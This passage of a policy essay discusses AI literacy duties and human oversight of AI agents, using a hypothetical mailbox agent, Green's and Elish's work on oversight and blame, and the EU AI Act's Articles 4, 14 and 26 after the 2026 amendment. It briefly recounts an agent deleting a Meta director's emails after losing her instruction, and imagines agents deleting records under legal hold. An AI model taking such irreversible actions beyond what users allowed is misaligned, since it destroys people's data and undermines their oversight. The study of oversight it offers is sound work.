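Some policies already prescribe human oversight, and Green (2021) examined 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Such policies protect people only if the overseers can do the job, and someone who doesn't understand a system can't oversee it well. An organisation that relies on oversight must therefore make sure its overseers are capable.

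This is probably the strongest of the arguments because it doesn't assume that training works. If no course can prepare the office manager to judge the agent's deletions, the company may not rely on her approval. But to judge them well she needs working controls and enough rest to pay attention, as well as AI literacy. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. Companies and policymakers tell users to double-check what AI produces but give them almost no means of doing it well, and a rule that only added a course would not change this.

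The last argument is that basic safety should not depend on a person's education. If literacy protects people from agents' mistakes, those with less of it are less protected. Nama cites figures showing that 49% of rural residents in the Asia-Pacific region use the internet, compared with 83% of urban residents. These figures don't measure the ability to supervise an agent, but people who are rarely online have probably had fewer chances to learn how.

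Summer Yue's lost emails complicate this argument. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes people worrying that if this could happen to a senior Meta director, less technical users would have little way to intervene. But Yue's expertise had not prevented the problem. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. If the product had blocked every deletion until the user approved it, it would have protected a beginner as much as it protected her. Unequal literacy is therefore a reason both to teach users and to build products that require less knowledge.

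### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes and the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. He thinks training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. He also points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

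One of Green's examples is close to an AI literacy lesson. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when deciding sentences. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required that COMPAS come with a list of the concerns people had raised about it. Green objects that this gave judges conflicting guidance, because the court also praised such tools as reliable. Judges also can't learn from a general warning which scores are wrong. Green thinks that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, it should have kept judges from using it until it improved.

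A company could use AI literacy as the same kind of excuse. If asked why its agent is allowed to permanently delete mail, the company could answer that everyone who supervises the agent has passed a course.

Green's remedy is "institutional oversight". A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however good the oversight. In other cases, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision requires. Green would assume that human oversight doesn't work until an agency proves otherwise, so the agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing this in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm, and monitoring those professionals once it is in use. The public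 or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm.

The company could do something similar before it lets an agent delete mail. Several employees would supervise the agent on a copy of the mailbox that includes folders the company must keep. If they approved the deletion of those folders, the company would either remove the agent's permission to delete mail or send its deletion requests to the legal department. If trained employees caught the problem and untrained ones didn't, the company would have a good reason to require the training. Green's proposal is therefore compatible with a literacy requirement, as long as the organisation first shows that the training helps.

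Some of Green's proposal fits offices poorly. He wrote about government decisions such as bail and welfare, and although he says much of his analysis applies elsewhere, an elected body can't review every company's mailbox. The research he relied on also predates today's agents. In a later experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people caught far more harmful requests with some kinds of prompt than with others. When design matters this much, it makes more sense to require evidence for each design than to assume that all oversight fails.

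Green also objects that even a perfect overseer can only correct an algorithm's mistakes, and some systems would be unjust even if they made none. Better training would not solve this problem, and effective oversight would make it harder for critics to argue that nobody should use such a system.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

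One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of a water level they needed to know, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. News coverage still focused on human error.

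Elish finds the same pattern after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in planes where pilots monitor more than they steer. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on that model. The official report also listed insufficient training among the causes, and this lack of training was arguably a failing of the institutions that trained the pilots.

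Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the police, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

AI literacy training could make this kind of blame easier. Once the office manager has a certificate, her company can say that she should have known better, and the course may cost it less than fixing the agent's permissions. But this depends on who has the legal duty. A mistake would count against her if the law required her to be AI-literate, but if it required her employer to prepare her, a missing or useless course would count against the employer. Literacy may also help her defend herself. Elish warns that people who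 believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish's few cases cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed, and she writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But her cases suggest that investigating before blaming anyone protects operators.

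### Box-ticking and slow curricula

A literacy duty may also become a paperwork exercise. An employer could show all staff an hour-long video, file the certificates and change nothing else. Green describes a similar loophole in laws that restrict solely automated decisions, which lets organisations avoid the restrictions by having a person rubber-stamp each decision.

Training could be judged by whether people approve fewer harmful actions afterwards, but few employers could measure this alone. Suppose untrained staff catch 40% of harmful actions and trained staff catch 60%. A study in which each person faces one harmful action would need about 100 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. A vendor or a public body could run such a study, and small firms could then choose a course that it had shown to work.

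Another objection is Nama's point that curricula change more slowly than products. He estimates, without citing a source, that an update begun in 2026 would reach classrooms between 2031 and 2033. The update also would not help an office manager who has already left school.

Schools could respond by teaching principles that change slowly, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and not treating its report as proof of what it did. Nama favours lessons built into products, which would keep up with the technology, but vendors profit when people use their agents, so they are unlikely to be the best teachers of when not to use one.

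### Who should answer for the deletion?

Suppose the office manager approves the deletion of the supplier's folder and the company loses records under legal hold. According to *Don't blame me*, moral responsibility typically has a causal condition, that the person's action led to the outcome, and an epistemic condition, that the person understood enough about the decision. Her click helped cause the loss, so her responsibility depends largely on what she understood and why she didn't understand more.

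In one version, she has had no training. The prompt names the supplier, but she approves the deletion because she assumes that the agent checks for legal holds. The company should answer for most of this, because it gave her the task without preparing her and announced the hold only in a memo. If she remembers the memo, her lack of training is a much weaker excuse, since she doesn't need to know anything about AI to refuse. If trained employees would also have approved the deletion, the company's main mistake was letting one person's click destroy records it had to keep, rather than failing to train her.

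Now suppose the prompt asked her only to approve the removal of "41 inactive folders". She couldn't have learned from any course that the supplier's folder was among them. The vendor should answer for leaving out the fact she needed most, and the company shares the blame if it ignored a setting that would have listed the names. A trained user might have refused to approve a list she couldn't see. She bears some responsibility for not looking if the names were one click away, but far less if the product didn't show them at all.

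She also needs to be able to prove what the prompt showed her. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent may combine parts from several companies, and the person supervising it may depend on logs that somebody else controls. If the only surviving record is of her approving the deletion, she will look responsible whatever the prompt showed. The vendor should therefore keep a copy of each prompt as the user saw it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that such records can become a form of surveillance, so the company would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

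The hardest version is the one in which she was trained but tired. The prompt named the supplier, and she had learned to be careful with permanent deletions, but she approved this deletion without reading the prompt because it was her fortieth that afternoon. She looks more to blame than in the other versions because she had both the training and the information. But Sterz and colleagues, who count attention as part of self-control, note that other conditions for effective oversight may depend on it. Here, she didn't know what she was approving because she was too tired to read the prompt.

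The reason for her tiredness therefore matters. If the company set a Friday deadline and let the agent send forty prompts in an afternoon, it should answer for most of the loss. If she could have stopped without penalty but carried on to finish the job, she bears more of the responsibility. Green similarly would not completely excuse people who oversee algorithms, but would make their accountability depend on whether they could reasonably be expected to do the task. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered many prompts rarely refused a dangerous command. A company that knows this can hardly expect careful answers after a long series of prompts.

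### Duties for vendors, employers, schools and users

These cases suggest that people and organisations should answer for what they control. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to develop models of who controls each decision and resource in an agent's work, and of when a duty to monitor, step in or pay compensation should pass from one party to another. If duties depend on control, most of them belong to vendors and employers.

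Vendors control the prompts, the default permissions and the stop button. The arguments support giving them a duty to build agents that people with ordinary knowledge can supervise, and to explain an agent's powers before a user grants them. Vendors should also test how often typical users catch harmful actions and publish the results. These duties matter most for people who use agents at home, who have no employer to train them or check the settings.

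Employers decide who supervises an agent, how much time supervisors have and what the agent can access. Training supervisors should be part of a broader duty to show that the oversight works before relying on it. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to choose supervisors with enough expertise to judge the work, and to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. If an employer has no evidence that its staff can catch harmful deletions, it should not let an agent delete anything permanently on their approval alone.

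The arguments about general skills and unequal protection support a public duty to teach AI literacy. Schools can teach the basics, but adults need publicly funded courses too. These arguments support offering education to everyone, rather than requiring it before people can use an agent.

Users have a smaller duty to use whatever knowledge and choices they have. The office manager should refuse a deletion she knows is wrong, ask the legal department when she is unsure, and avoid giving the agent access it doesn't need. The risk to third parties might one day justify licensing the people who supervise the most dangerous agents, but only if somebody develops a test that predicts who will prevent harm.

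## What laws and official guidance now require

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act place duties on employers and developers concerning the people who use or oversee AI systems. Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of an organisation's staff, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26(2) governs whom an organisation may appoint as overseers. Only Article 4 applies so far, and the EU softened it in July 2026.

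### Article 4 before and after the amendment

Article 4 binds providers, which develop AI systems or place them on the market, and deployers, which use them under their own authority in professional activity. From 2 February 2025, both had to do their best to make sure that their staff, and anyone else operating or using AI systems on their behalf, had what the Act called a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. Providers and deployers had to consider what these people already knew, the context in which the systems would be used, and the people they would be used on.

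The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, with the same factors in mind. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls this a relaxation because the law no longer demands a particular outcome. The think tank Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes the change more favourably, saying that the duty now focuses on what organisations do and still requires them to make informed choices about training.

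The old duty already required only best efforts, but the word "sufficient" gave an authority grounds to ask whether the office manager knew enough to supervise a mailbox agent. Now the authority can ask only whether her company took suitable measures to prepare her. The company could still fall short if it showed all its staff the same video about chatbots, because its measures must fit the context in which people use AI, and she supervises an agent that can delete records.

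### How the duty nearly moved to governments

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further. It would have removed companies' duty and had the Commission and the member states encourage companies to provide training instead.

A compromise text that the Council's presidency circulated to governments in February 2026 kept this approach. According to the draft, a single duty for every kind of organisation was ineffective and burdened smaller companies in particular. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Estonia objected that AI literacy is necessary for competitiveness and relevant to every job. It suggested that governments help companies, especially small ones, meet the duty instead of taking it over themselves.

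The final act is much closer to Estonia's suggestion. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. Companies still have a duty, but a weaker one. The Commission and member states must support companies' efforts. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations.

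The stated reasons for the change also shifted. The final preamble no longer claims that a general duty is ineffective, only that stringent obligations would not suit every organisation. It repeats that data indicate an extra burden on smaller enterprises, but gives no figures. It also does not discuss whether literacy training prevents harm, so the amendment is poor evidence either way on that question.

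### Whom Article 4 covers

Article 4 requires organisations to take AI literacy measures only for staff and others who deal with AI systems on their behalf. Some summaries make it sound broader. Data Protection Report, for example, lists "affected persons" among those who need to be AI literate. The phrase comes from the Act's definition of AI literacy, which refers to the skills, knowledge and understanding of providers, deployers and affected persons but imposes no duty.

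A bank that uses an AI system to score loan applicants must prepare the employees who use the system. It must consider the applicants when deciding what those employees need to learn, but it doesn't have to teach the applicants anything. *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers the Commission published in 2025, therefore describes the protection of affected people as indirect.

The office manager's company is a deployer, so the duty covers her as a member of its staff. It would also cover an outside contractor who ran the agent for the company. The former supplier is only an affected person. The company owes suppliers no training, but it should consider them when it prepares the manager.

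Someone who uses an agent privately is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. A person who lets an agent tidy a family inbox therefore has no duty under Article 4. Usually nobody has a duty under it to teach them either, because an ordinary customer doesn't operate the agent on behalf of its developer, who is the provider. A freelance bookkeeper who uses the same agent for clients' accounts is a deployer, because that is professional work.

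Chatbots have also had to identify themselves as automated since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An agent that writes to the supplier would probably have to do the same. This would partly address Nama's concern that people should know when they are dealing with an agent, but it wouldn't tell the supplier that the agent may also delete their old correspondence.

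### What an employer has to do

Under the Commission's answers, an organisation should at least make sure that its people have a general understanding of AI, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer and what risks the systems it uses pose, and build its training on that analysis. Even a company whose employees use ChatGPT only to write advertisements or translate text should tell them about specific risks, such as false statements that sound plausible. Asking staff to read a product's instructions may not be enough.

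When asked about a company whose employees use an AI tool with a human in the loop, the Commission replied that both the employees and the person in the loop need skills suited to that system. Having someone approve an agent's actions therefore does not fulfil the company's duty, because the company must also prepare that person.

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecoms and energy, explains on a page also called *AI Literacy* that the amended article doesn't require employers to have certificates, a standard course or a dedicated AI officer. Authorities won't routinely check employers' plans in advance. The regulator suggests three stages of training: the basics of data and AI, then the organisation's own systems and their risks, then training for specific roles. It recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part.

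The Commission wrote its answers before the amendment, but the advice seems to have changed little. Okdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización*, a Spanish news article on the rules after July 2026, still includes the ChatGPT example and still reports that certificates are not required and internal records are optional.

The European Commission has published a collection of more than 40 AI literacy programmes that employers can use as models. The Commission checks the entries for transparency and reliability but doesn't evaluate them, and it warns that copying one does not automatically count as compliance.

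Employers therefore have a lot of freedom but little guidance on agents. Neither the Commission's four minimum steps nor the German regulator's outline of course content mentions granting permissions, reading an approval prompt or stopping a task halfway. An employer could cover all of these under "role-specific" training, but one that followed the outline without thinking about agents could easily miss them.

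Interface tries to make the duty more concrete with three cumulative tiers:

- Everyone within the organisation's remit learns what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell.
- People whose jobs require AI also learn the limits of their particular systems, how to check outputs and when to refer a problem to somebody else.
- People who operate or oversee high-risk systems also learn to recognise malfunctions and to know when and how to intervene or override. The organisation documents an assessment of their competence and reviews it at least once a year or when the system changes.

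The tiers sensibly follow a person's role rather than their seniority. Their weakness is that the top tier depends on the legal meaning of "high-risk". The office manager would probably belong to the second tier, because clearing out a mailbox is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. Yet when the agent proposes to delete the supplier's folder, she needs to know when and how to intervene. An employer that adopts the tiers could correct this by moving anyone who approves irreversible actions to the top one.

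Interface also recommends delaying certificates until researchers have validated a way to measure AI literacy, because certificates introduced now might encourage box-ticking and untested courses.

### Overseers of high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 are much more specific about oversight. They apply to high-risk systems, which are classified mainly by their use. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses whether someone can get a loan, and AI safety components in critical infrastructure.

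Under Article 14, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

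When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This goes beyond literacy, because an overseer who fully understands the system but needs a manager's permission to reject its output would lack the required authority.

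According to Cabral (2025), a human overseer needs specialised knowledge of the system in question, while Article 4 calls for more general knowledge of the systems an organisation uses and of their benefits and dangers. A company could therefore satisfy Article 4 and still have nobody qualified to oversee its recruitment software.

The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight requires. The stop button and the power to override give the overseer causal power, and the requirements on understanding and interpretation give her epistemic access. Self-control gets less attention. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't prevent it, and neither article limits how many decisions a person may face in a given period. "Necessary support" could include breaks and a manageable workload, though the article doesn't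 mention either. Neither article expressly bars a company from choosing an overseer who benefits from approving the output.

These duties would have applied to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the amendment's preamble. Until those dates, the AI Act does not oblige an employer to give the person overseeing a hiring system the authority to reject its recommendations.

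Even after 2027, many agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that empties a mailbox can destroy records permanently, yet it is far less likely to count as high-risk than a program that only ranks CVs. If the office manager's agent started screening job applications that arrived in the mailbox, her company might need a qualified overseer for the screening. For the deletions, the company would still have only the duty in Article 4.

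### Guidance outside the EU

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls, and enable end users to use agents responsibly.

The framework gives users only part of the responsibility. Under it, organisations should tell people what an agent can do and what data it can access, and train employees who use agents in their work. They should also decide in advance which steps need human approval, especially irreversible ones. In the mailbox case, this would mean training the office manager and requiring human approval before any permanent deletion. The framework is therefore closer than Article 4 to what the evidence on prompts and working conditions suggests, but it is not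 legally binding.

US federal work on AI literacy has mostly been about education and skills. Interface describes a 2025 executive order that promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships but does not require employers to take part. It also notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework never uses the term "AI literacy" and calls only for staff to receive risk training relevant to their duties.

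The US Department of Labor released a voluntary AI literacy framework in February 2026. It suggests that courses teach people to understand how AI works, explore its uses, direct it effectively, evaluate its outputs and use it responsibly. It focuses mainly on generative AI, so it is more useful to people who ask a chatbot for a report than to those who must decide what an AI agent may delete.

| Rule or guidance | Is it binding? | Does it address agents? | What does it ask? |
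|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Yes, in its current form since July 2026 | Only as one kind of AI system | Organisations support the AI literacy of staff and others acting for them |
| EU, Articles 14 and 26(2) | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in high-risk uses | Providers make oversight possible, and deployers choose capable overseers |
| Singapore, agentic AI framework | No | Yes, specifically | Organisations inform users, train employees and set points for approval |
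| US, Labor Department framework | No | Not mainly | Course providers teach five areas of AI literacy |

Other governments have concentrated on reaching large numbers of people. Britain is working with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030, and people who complete the short courses earn a government-backed digital badge. China's education ministry required primary and secondary schools to include AI in their teaching from 2025, but this binding rule does not cover employers who deploy AI. Interface concludes that the EU was the first jurisdiction to place a binding AI literacy duty on organisations across the whole economy.

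### Enforcement and compliance so far

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules, have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. No authority appears to have announced a fine or other sanction for breaching it by that autumn. This is weak evidence of how strict they will be, because they had held the power for only a few months and the article's wording had changed just before they received it.

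Penalties for breaching Article 4 will differ between countries because the AI Act, which sets maximum fines for many other breaches, leaves these to national law. According to the Commission's answers, any sanction must be proportionate, and may be more likely if an incident resulted from a lack of training or guidance. Once Articles 14 and 26 apply, large companies that breach them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million.

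Employers may also be sued over poor training. The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but they can sue under national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. If the supplier lost a lawsuit because of the deletion, it might argue that the company had let an unprepared employee approve it. The company's training records would then be important evidence. A record that the manager had attended an hour on chatbots would show that the company had given her some training but hadn't prepared her for this task.

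The EU's own AI Office has been more active, though its first formal requests for information were not about AI literacy. It sent them to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

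The AI Office may still become important for agents, because it also oversees AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. These seem to include agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The Office could therefore examine how such a product meets the rules that apply to it, while national authorities check whether the companies using it have prepared their staff.

Nobody seems to have published a survey showing how many organisations comply with Article 4. Interface cites Eurostat data showing that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, so the duty already covers many companies. It also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 77% of firms worldwide planned to train employees to work alongside AI, but firms may not have carried out those plans. Interface thinks most employers' training focuses on productivity,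 and such training may not cover what can go wrong.

It also says that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. This was a serious problem while the law required a sufficient level of literacy, because an employer could not tell which course would achieve it. The amendment makes the problem less serious, since an employer can now comply by taking suitable measures whether or not they work. Whether they work still matters as much to the office manager as it did before.
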